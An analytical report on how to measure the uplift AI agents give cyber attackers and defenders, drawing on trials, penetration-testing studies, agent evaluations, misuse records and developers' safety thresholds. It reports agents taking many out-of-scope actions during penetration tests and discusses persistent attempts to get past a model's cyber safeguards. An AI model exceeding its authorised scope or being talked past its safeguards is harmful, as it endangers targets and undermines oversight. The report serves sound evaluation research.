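In the invented contest, offering teams an agent raised their success rate by 8 percentage points, but the estimated gain among teams that used AI because of the offer was 20 points. Both figures are correct because the first measures the effect of having access to the tool and the second estimates the effect of using it. Someone who asks how much of a tester's result is due to AI may want to know either of these effects, or which steps of the work the AI performed. A randomised trial measures the effect of access directly. Estimating the effect of use requires further assumptions, and finding out who did which step requires a detailed record of the work.

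### From access to use

Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group of testers an assistant and ask the other half to work without AI. In the first group 80% use AI, and in the second 20% use it secretly. Half of the first group break into the network, compared with 40% of the second, so the effect of access is 10 percentage points. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed how to estimate the effect of use from figures like these:

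> effect of use = difference in results between the groups ÷ difference in the share of people using AI
>
> = (50 − 40) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 17 percentage points

This is the complier effect, which applies only to compliers, the people who use AI if they are given it and don't otherwise. The next table shows why. It sorts the testers by what they would do in each group.

| Type of tester | Share of testers | Success rate if given the assistant | Success rate if not |
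|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses AI | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses AI only if given it (complier) | 60% | 53% | 37% |
| Never uses AI | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Testers who always or never use AI behave the same way in both groups, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The whole 10 points must come from the compliers, who make up 60% of the testers, so the average effect among compliers is about 17 points (10 divided by 0.6).

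Simpler comparisons would give the wrong answer here because the keenest AI users in this example are also the strongest testers. Comparing everyone who used AI with everyone who didn't gives a gap of 22 points (56% against 34%). Dropping everyone who ignored their assignment gives a gap of 20 points (55% against 35%).

Applying the formula to the contest assumes that the offer affects results only through the use of AI. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist point out. Suppose testers who aren't offered the assistant get discouraged, and this alone lowers their success rate by 2 points. The true effect of use is then 8 ÷ 0.6, or about 13 points, but the formula still gives 17.

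It also assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off using AI. This could fail if the trial supplies an unfamiliar agent, because a tester who dislikes it might use no AI at all but would have secretly used a favourite chatbot in the other group. As in the contest, the division also widens the margin of error, by a factor of ten if 60% of one group and 50% of the other use AI.

Researchers must also decide what counts as use. In the field experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), over 90% of workers with access to the assistant Copilot tried it, but many didn't use it regularly. For one analysis, the study therefore counted people as users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. But the resulting estimate attributes any benefit that lighter users got to the regular users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial in Alibaba's customer service, avoided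 a cut-off by measuring the share of work that involved AI. A security trial could measure the share of tasks or hours.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the effect of access the main result and using the complier effect as a check. The effect of access suits an employer, because some staff will ignore any tool the company buys. A developer worried about determined attackers has more reason to care about the effect of use, although attackers may not resemble the compliers in a trial. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, everyone with access used the agent, so the two effects are the same if nobody in the other group secretly used AI.

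### Augmentation and synergy

Knowing that AI helped a tester still doesn't tell a company whether it needs both of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two comparisons:

> augmentation = result of person with AI − result of person alone
>
> synergy = result of person with AI − the better of person alone and AI alone

Augmentation is how much better a person performs with AI than without it. Synergy is a stricter test because the person and the AI together must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Yu and colleagues ran their agent alone on the same network, so both can be calculated from their results.

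| Outcome | Person alone | Person with agent | Agent alone (one run) | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | +39.20 | −10.05 |
| Mean findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 | +9.7 | −6.7 |
| Reached an internal machine | 15% | 65% | No | +50 points | +50 points |
| Mean out-of-scope actions | 0.4 | 25.3 | 73 | 24.9 more (worse) | 24.9 more (worse) |

The average tester with the agent scored lower than the agent alone, but testers with the agent did better on internal access than either testers or the agent working alone. A client who wants a long list of weaknesses would therefore conclude that a tester isn't worth paying for, while a client who wants to know how far an intruder could get would conclude that one is.

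However, the agent ran only once. If repeated runs had averaged 60 points, synergy on score would be about +6 instead of −10. The result for internal access is just as uncertain. An agent that gained access in 65% of its runs, as often as the assisted testers did, would fail 35% of the time on a single attempt. Three failures in a row would make a 65% rate unlikely, but it would take 19 to make the unaided testers' 15% rate equally unlikely. The model cost about $7 per participant, so 20 runs of similar length would have cost roughly $140.

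More runs would also reduce a bias in the definition of synergy. When researchers pick the better of two measured averages, the one they pick tends to be too high by chance. Suppose people and agent are equally good, with a true average of 60, and each measured average has a standard error of 5. The higher of the two will be about 63 on average, so a combination that also scores 60 will seem about 3 points worse.

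A company could also have the tester and the agent work separately and pool their findings. Adding the agent's 22 findings to an average unaided tester's 5.6 would give between 22 and 28, depending on the overlap. That is more than the 15.3 they found together, but this arrangement would seldom reach the internal network unless the agent does better in other runs.

### What experiments in other fields found

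Research on people working with AI in other fields covers far more tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people did better with AI than without it (augmentation, g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

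Synergy depended heavily on who was better at the task. It averaged +0.46 when people alone beat the AI and −0.54 when the AI alone beat people. One of the studies included shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The penetration-testing results fit this pattern. Synergy was negative on score, where the agent beat the average person, and positive on internal access, where people did better than the agent. But these results come from one network and one run of the agent, which is too little evidence to confirm the pattern.

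Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as analysts do when they sort alerts, and +0.19 when they created something, although the second figure wasn't significantly different from zero. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the results may not apply to AI agents.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, it estimated augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. The studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so the similar pattern is good evidence that negative synergy isn't limited to older systems. But only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

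In this newer analysis, combinations showed more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is weak evidence for having the agent do the routine scanning and the tester choose the targets, for example, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were given the correct answers during the task. Synergy averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with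 feedback and −0.31 without).

None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do. This matters particularly in security because feedback varies so much between jobs. A penetration tester often learns within minutes whether an attack worked, but an analyst who wrongly clears a phishing email may never hear about it. In a trial of alert triage, researchers could tell half of the assisted analysts the right answer after each practice case, then compare how often each half accepts the assistant's mistakes.

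### Dividing the credit

A manager may still want to split the assisted testers' 65.95 points between the person and the agent. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, adds the contributors in every possible order and averages what each one adds. With two contributors, there are two orders:

| Order | Agent adds | Person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, then agent | 65.95 − 26.75 = 39.20 | 26.75 |
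| Agent first, then person | 76 | 65.95 − 76 = −10.05 |
| Average | 57.60 | 8.35 |

The rule gives the agent about 57.6 points and the person about 8.4, which add up to the total. This split is a convention, not a causal finding. It averages the two orders in which the agent and the person can be added, so it doesn't describe the choice facing a company that already has one of them. Adding the agent to a tester the company already employs raises the total by 39.20 points, while adding a tester to an agent it already runs lowers the total by 10.05.

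The split also depends on how the manager sets up the calculation. For internal access, the same rule gives the person 40 of the 65 percentage points and the agent 25. The manager could also count the agent as two contributors, the model and the software that runs its commands, and assume that each is useless without the other. The person's share of the score for the same work would then rise from 8.4 points to about 14.5.

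### What people did during the tests

To see how testers and the agent worked together, Yu and colleagues split the record of each assisted session at every substantive message from the tester, which gave 1,131 interventions. For each one, two experts independently coded the testing activity under way, the purpose of the message, and the agent's response. They coded the response by comparing the agent's line of attack before the message with its actions between that message and the next.

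Messages could have more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than 1,131.

| Purpose of the message | Number | Agent continued its line of attack | Agent switched to another | Agent added another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer: choose a target, method or next step | 544 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Constrain: set a limit or stop the agent | 243 | 54% | 44% | 1% |
| Inform: supply facts or results | 196 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
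| Approve: accept a proposed action | 193 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Check: ask for information or proof | 146 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Correct: point out an error | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| All interventions | 1,131 | 65% | 31% | 4% |

The experts agreed well on what testers wanted, with Cohen's kappa averaging 0.89 across the six purposes, and somewhat less on the activity (0.75) and the agent's response (0.71). A third expert reviewed the disagreements.

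In 54% of the interventions, the agent had stopped and was waiting for a reply. In those cases, testers steered it about twice as often as they approved its plan. When testers intervened without being asked, 39% of their messages set a limit or stopped the agent.

Some of the testers' interventions seem to have mattered a lot. One tester's agent reported that it had run out of ways to take control of a machine. The tester told it to explore more widely, and it broke in elsewhere and reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A third moved the agent from a web application where it had stalled to the one that led into the network. When the agent worked alone, it kept attacking the application where it had stalled. The agent also helped a tester in one session by noticing that they had misread the network's routing information.

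Counting commands would miss these contributions, because the agent did most of the technical work and a tester's decisive message might be one sentence long. But the coded responses don't prove that the messages caused the changes. Testers may step in just when an attack has stalled, and the agent might have switched targets anyway.

On a virtual network, researchers could test whether a person's message helped the agent by saving the state of the machines and the conversation just before the message, then running the agent forward 20 times with it and 20 times without it. If the agent reached the internal network in 12 of the runs with the message and 3 of the runs without it, the message almost certainly helped. This would estimate the effect of one message at one moment, which is much closer to what people mean when they ask who deserves credit for a break-in.

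### Why heavy users scored higher

The 20 assisted testers each intervened between 8 and 182 times, and those who intervened more tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation between tokens used and score was 0.54.

Success may itself lead to more interventions. Testers made 31% of their interventions, the largest share, while extending an attack from access they had already gained, and a tester who gains more access has more of this work to direct. Skill could also produce the correlation, if stronger testers score higher and see more opportunities to guide the agent. The correlation therefore doesn't show that testers should send more messages or buy more tokens.

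Individual results vary too much to give a simple rule about how interventions affect scores. Two testers each used about 500 million tokens. One intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester scored 126 with 27 interventions, but used about three times as many tokens as the second. To find out whether intervening more helps, researchers would have to randomly assign testers to different conditions, such as a limit of 20 messages or no limit.

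### Testing the parts separately

A trial that gives people an agent usually changes several things at once, including the model, the software around it, the training and perhaps how hard people work. Adding conditions can separate their effects. In this invented trial, each group of testers gets one of two models, either in a chat window or in agent software, and the figures show the percentage who reach the internal network:

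| | Chat window | Agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35% | 42% |
| Newer model | 45% | 65% |

Switching from the older model to the newer one adds 10 points in a chat window and 23 in the agent software. Switching from the chat window to the agent software adds 7 points with the older model and 20 with the newer one. Making both changes adds 30 points, which is 13 more than the separate gains of 10 and 7 combined. Those 13 points appear only when the newer model and the agent software are used together, so they can't sensibly be credited to either one alone.

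The effect of training also needs to be separated from the effect of the tool. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with traditional resources or a language model, and also tested the effect of giving them conceptual maps. AI access raised average performance but helped some people far more than others, and the maps made the results less uneven. A security version could give four groups of testers AI, a written testing procedure, both, or neither. If the procedure helped testers without AI as much as those with it, the company could get that part of the gain without buying an agent.

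Effort is harder to separate because AI access may itself make people work harder. Researchers could randomly offer half of the testers with AI and half of those without it a bonus for working the full eight hours. If the bonus raises the unaided testers' hours to match the assisted testers' but the gap in results barely shrinks, extra hours explain little of the AI's effect.

Added conditions can also show what kind of human help an agent needs. In one condition, a simple program could reply "keep going and try another way in" whenever the agent stops. If the agent then reached the internal network as often as it did with professional testers, the testers' main contribution to getting inside would have been persistence, which is easy to automate. A group of novices using the same agent would show how much security expertise adds beyond persistence.

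Researchers can also take the tool away and see what people can still do. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant, then had everyone answer follow-up questions without it. On the main task, AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more. On the follow-up, less educated people who had used AI scored only 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and the more educated group showed no significant gain. The two tasks differ, but most of the benefit seems to have depended on having the tool.

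For penetration testers, the follow-up could be a short interview, without AI, about how the attack worked and how to fix the flaw. Clients ask those questions, and a tester who had only passed on the agent's findings would struggle to answer them.

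## From a trial result to a claim about real attacks and defence

A trial measures performance only on a practice task, even if it separates the agent's contribution from the tester's. Governments and AI developers want to know how many more real attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. The answers also depend on the parts of an attack that the trial left out, how many people attack and how often, and how defenders respond.

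### How gains multiply along an attack chain

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of completing each step they reach. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. A gain of 10 percentage points per step more than doubles the chance that the attack succeeds, so a reader who saw only a trial of one step could badly underestimate the effect.

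The opposite mistake is just as easy to make if AI doesn't help with one hard step. Suppose the fifth step is getting the data out unnoticed, and attackers succeed only 10% of the time.

| What AI does | Each of the first four steps | Fifth step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Adds 10 points to each of the first four steps | 70% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Makes the first four steps certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
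| Adds 10 points to the fifth step only | 60% | 20% | 2.6% |

Perfect help with the first four steps can't raise the overall success rate above 10%. Adding 10 percentage points to the bottleneck alone raises it slightly more than adding 10 points to each of the other steps.

Tests of recent models show a similar pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compares this OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score rose from 94% to 100% on network attack challenges and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, the score rose from 51% to 52%. If an attack needed one success of each kind, the chance of completing it would rise from 41% to only 52%.

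### More attacks or harder attacks

An attacker who tries 100 companies with a 7.8% chance at each will break into about eight. Raising the chance to 16.8% gives about 17 victims, and so does trying 216 companies at the original chance. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first change capability uplift and the second throughput uplift. Throughput uplift mostly hurts companies that were already easy to attack, while capability uplift can put better-defended ones at risk.

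The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described something close to throughput uplift. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers' agents searched faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Some of these attackers would probably have attacked by hand anyway, so the rise in AI-assisted attacks may be larger than the rise in attacks caused by AI.

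### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages of an attack that used to demand scarce skill or months of work. They propose tracking this the way economists track inflation, by repeatedly measuring the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves. They chose seven types of attack for the basket, from phishing to the use of previously unknown flaws, partly by studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks.

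To find out which phases of an attack cost the most, the researchers asked ten Google security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, the experts estimated the working days and money that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

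| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious software (weaponisation) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Studying the target (reconnaissance) | 7 | 19% |
| Stealing, spying or destroying (actions on objectives) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the software | 2 | 3% |

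If AI halved the cost of building the malicious software, the average attack would become 18% cheaper. Making installation free would save only 3%, so a trial that found a huge time saving on installation would be weak evidence that AI makes attacks like these much cheaper.

The estimates come from one company's staff and concern some of the most famous attacks in history, so ordinary cybercrime may have different bottlenecks. A phase can also cost little to attempt and still stop most attackers, because a low cost doesn't imply a high chance of success. The framework is meant to produce a score for how much a model reduces costs, but the published tests mainly give success rates for a model working alone. A trial that timed professionals on each phase, with and without AI, could supply the missing figures.

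### SaferAI's nine risk models

Lower costs are still some way from harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, tried to cover the whole distance. They modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

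> expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

These invented figures show how moderate changes combine:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | +40% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | +10% |
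| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $27.7 million | +177% |

A trial might measure the rise from 5% to 7%. By itself, that would increase the harm only to $14 million.

Murray and colleagues used crime data, case studies and expert review to estimate figures for a world without useful AI. They calculated the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, as in the example above. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

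Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors, and revised them after a group discussion. They also gave a plausible range for each estimate. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible harm instead of a single figure. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

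In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. The models showed no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

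Trial data could replace some of this judgement. Researchers could measure the chance of success at each step by starting some testers partway along the chain, as suggested earlier for RAND's trial. Recording how many hours of human attention each attempt takes would help them estimate how many attempts an attacker could make. They could also run trials with several models to check whether higher benchmark scores lead to more uplift, which the experts had to assume.

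But no trial can show how many people will turn to crime or how much their victims will lose. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities like these than about chances of success, partly because a chance can't exceed 100%. Trials would therefore improve the half of the model that the experts already disagree about less, although experts can agree and still be wrong.

### How quickly results age

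Any trial result in such a model also needs a date. RAND's human trial found mostly insignificant gains, using chatbots from 2025. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with frozen programs. One model did save time by building on progress that another had left behind on a target.

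RAND published the retest a month after the human trial, so the first result was soon out of date as a guide to current tools.

Models have improved equally fast on the cyber ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI reported that the average number of steps models completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026, with the same token budget. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an attack on one of the institute's small, weakly defended networks.

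The institute then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

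| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

After twelve successes in twelve runs, a true success rate below about 74% is implausible, but only on this network and under these conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more internal access than intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls but no team monitoring it, no cloud systems and no real users. The institute nevertheless describes the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

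A finding that AI gives no uplift may stop being true when the next model comes out, but a finding of large uplift over no AI usually holds for longer because attackers can keep using the old tool or switch to a better one. That uplift can still disappear if the developer withdraws the model or defenders fix the weaknesses it exploited.

### When the agent needs little help

Earlier sections warned against treating an agent's score as an estimate of uplift. For a novice with a very capable agent, though, the two can be almost the same. Suppose an agent working alone breaks into 90% of a set of networks:

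| | Without AI | With the agent | Uplift | Added to the agent's own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 90% | +88 points | 0 |
| Professional | 60% | 96% | +36 points | +6 points |

The novice hands the whole job to the agent, so their uplift is the agent's success rate minus their own. This difference is large because the novice could do little unaided. The professional uses the agent better but gains less because they start from 60%. In a trial like this, uplift mainly measures how far each person's unaided success rate falls below the agent's, so novices will almost inevitably gain most.

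The more useful figure is then the synergy in the last column, which shows what the skilled person adds. It matters to governments as well as employers, because governments have to judge whether an experienced criminal with an agent is much more dangerous than a beginner with the same agent. The number of dangerous attackers could grow very quickly if skill adds nothing, but the most serious threat still comes from a small group if skill adds a lot.

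Zero Energy couldn't show whether an expert would improve the results by counting successes, because the score was already 12 out of 12. An expert might still reduce the time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If an expert could steer a typical run to that result, they would save about two-thirds of the time and 70% of the cost. This estimate is rough, because the best run may have been lucky and an expert might not know which route to recommend.

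Harder targets would leave room for differences in success as well. Evasion looks promising for such a trial because Irregular's score of 52% leaves room for improvement, and an experienced attacker may know which actions will alert a security team. Researchers could randomly assign experts or novices to supervise the same agent on a defended network, then compare how often each group gets data out before the defenders notice.

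### Why attack and defence gains can't be subtracted

AI also helps defenders, so it is tempting to subtract one gain from the other. Suppose one trial finds that AI raises attackers' chance of breaking in by 20 points, and another finds that it raises defenders' chance of stopping an intruder by 20 points. Subtracting gives zero, but the real effect depends on where each side started:

| | Attackers break in | Defenders stop an intruder | Attacks that fully succeed |
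|---|---|---|---|
| Well-matched sides, no AI | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Well-matched sides, both with AI | 60% | 70% | 18% |
| Weaker attackers, no AI | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Weaker attackers, both with AI | 30% | 70% | 9% |

With the same two gains, successful attacks fall slightly in one case and nearly double in the other.

Even this calculation assumes that defenders stop AI-assisted intruders as often as ordinary ones. They might stop them more often, since Martin reports that current attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future agents may be stealthier. Most trials also measure different outcomes for attackers and defenders, such as a penetration tester's extra findings and an analyst's minutes saved per alert, so one result can't sensibly be subtracted from the other.

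Attackers and defenders may not adopt AI at the same speed. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can tolerate an agent failing on 99 networks, but a company whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server causes its own outage. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, but a patch protects a company only after someone installs it.

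### Putting both sides in one exercise

Researchers could measure the combined effect directly with an exercise in which live attackers face live defenders. They would randomly give AI to half of the attacking teams and half of the defending teams, then match the teams at random on identical networks. These invented results show how often the attackers steal a customer database within a day:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
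|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 30% | 15% |
| Attackers with AI | 60% | 25% |

AI raises the attackers' success rate by 30 points when defenders don't have AI, but by only 10 points when they do. Separate trials against unaided opponents would have shown a 30-point gain for attackers and a 15-point gain for defenders. Combining these gains with the 30% success rate without AI suggests that attacks would succeed 45% of the time if both sides had AI. The true figure is 25%, which is lower than the rate without AI.

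Releasing the AI might not make companies safer straight away. If 80% of attackers had it but only 40% of defenders did, and attackers chose targets at random, attacks would succeed about 42% of the time. Attackers who targeted companies without the AI would succeed even more often.

Unlike a passive network, live defenders can lock a stolen account, disconnect a machine or plant false information, so an attacker has to adapt and has a reason to avoid detection. Defenders also make mistakes under pressure. The exercise should include simulated employees who need the network, because otherwise defenders could win by unplugging it. Researchers should count the working time these employees lose as well as the data stolen.

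Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but point out that these cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Such tests also need many matches. With 40 matches in each cell of the table, the 20-point difference between AI's effect against aided and unaided defenders would have a margin of error of about 27 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 600 matches in total. Finer measures, such as hours until detection or machines lost, would require fewer matches.

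Existing exercises could serve as a starting point. Computer Weekly describes part of NATO's Locked Shields, in which teams defend an energy provider from sustained attack. That part alone uses nearly 70 physical industrial control devices and 100 virtual machines. Randomly giving some teams an AI agent would measure one row of the table, provided every team faced comparable attackers.

### What records of misuse can show

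Trials use stand-ins for attackers, but AI companies can see some real ones. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

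The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so an account could score highly even if nobody had found a victim. They say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

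Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. In fact, better detection could produce all of it. Suppose the attackers don't change at all, but Anthropic gets better at catching the more dangerous ones:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk accounts banned | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
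| Higher-risk accounts banned | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| Higher-risk share of banned accounts | 33% | 56% |

Guru and colleagues point out that attackers were also asking for more help with work inside networks. This could reflect a real change or better detection of that work. The analysis covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, and these may differ from the rest.

The more basic problem for measuring uplift is the lack of a comparison group. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That may well be true, but nobody knows how many techniques the same people would have used without Claude. They might have used ready-made hacking tools, bought help or switched to another company's model.

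Misuse records are still useful for designing trials. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, so a trial of a chat assistant would now miss how most of them work. The records also show which tasks real attackers give to AI, which researchers could use to weight the tasks in a trial.

### What developers' safety thresholds require

Developers' thresholds differ in whether they concern people with AI or AI alone, so they call for different evidence.

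| Threshold | What the developer must establish | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" level, first condition | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention | Tests of the model alone on real software |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level, second condition | The model can devise and carry out a new kind of complete attack on a hardened target from a general goal | Tests of the model alone on networks with no planted route |
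| Google's "Cyber uplift level 1" | The model's help adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | A trial with a no-AI group, combined with a risk model |
| Amazon's "material uplift" | Moderately skilled attackers gain materially from the model | A trial with such people and a definition of "material" |

Zero Energy comes close to testing the second of OpenAI's two alternative conditions, and AISI says its result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

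However, the rating depends on what counts as "hardened". AISI describes Zero Energy as well protected, and GPT-6 Astra defeated it every time. Yet Irregular reports that the same model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Both results can be correct if the targets differ, so a developer should specify which protections a hardened target must have and whether anyone is monitoring it.

These ratings also describe what a model can do, which may be far more than the public can get from it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure protection against a persistent user. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten against Astra would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts probably aren't independent,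 though, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Google's threshold is the hardest to test because it concerns harm. Suppose Google had to act if a model raised yearly harm in the invented ransomware example to more than $30 million. The best estimate, $27.7 million, would be below that limit. But if the trial's interval for the chance of success with AI ran from 5% to 11%, the estimated harm would range from about $20 million to $44 million, even if the other three factors were known exactly. Google could then claim only that the trial was too small to show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

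In that position, a developer should keep its safeguards in place. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra before its release, saying early results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.
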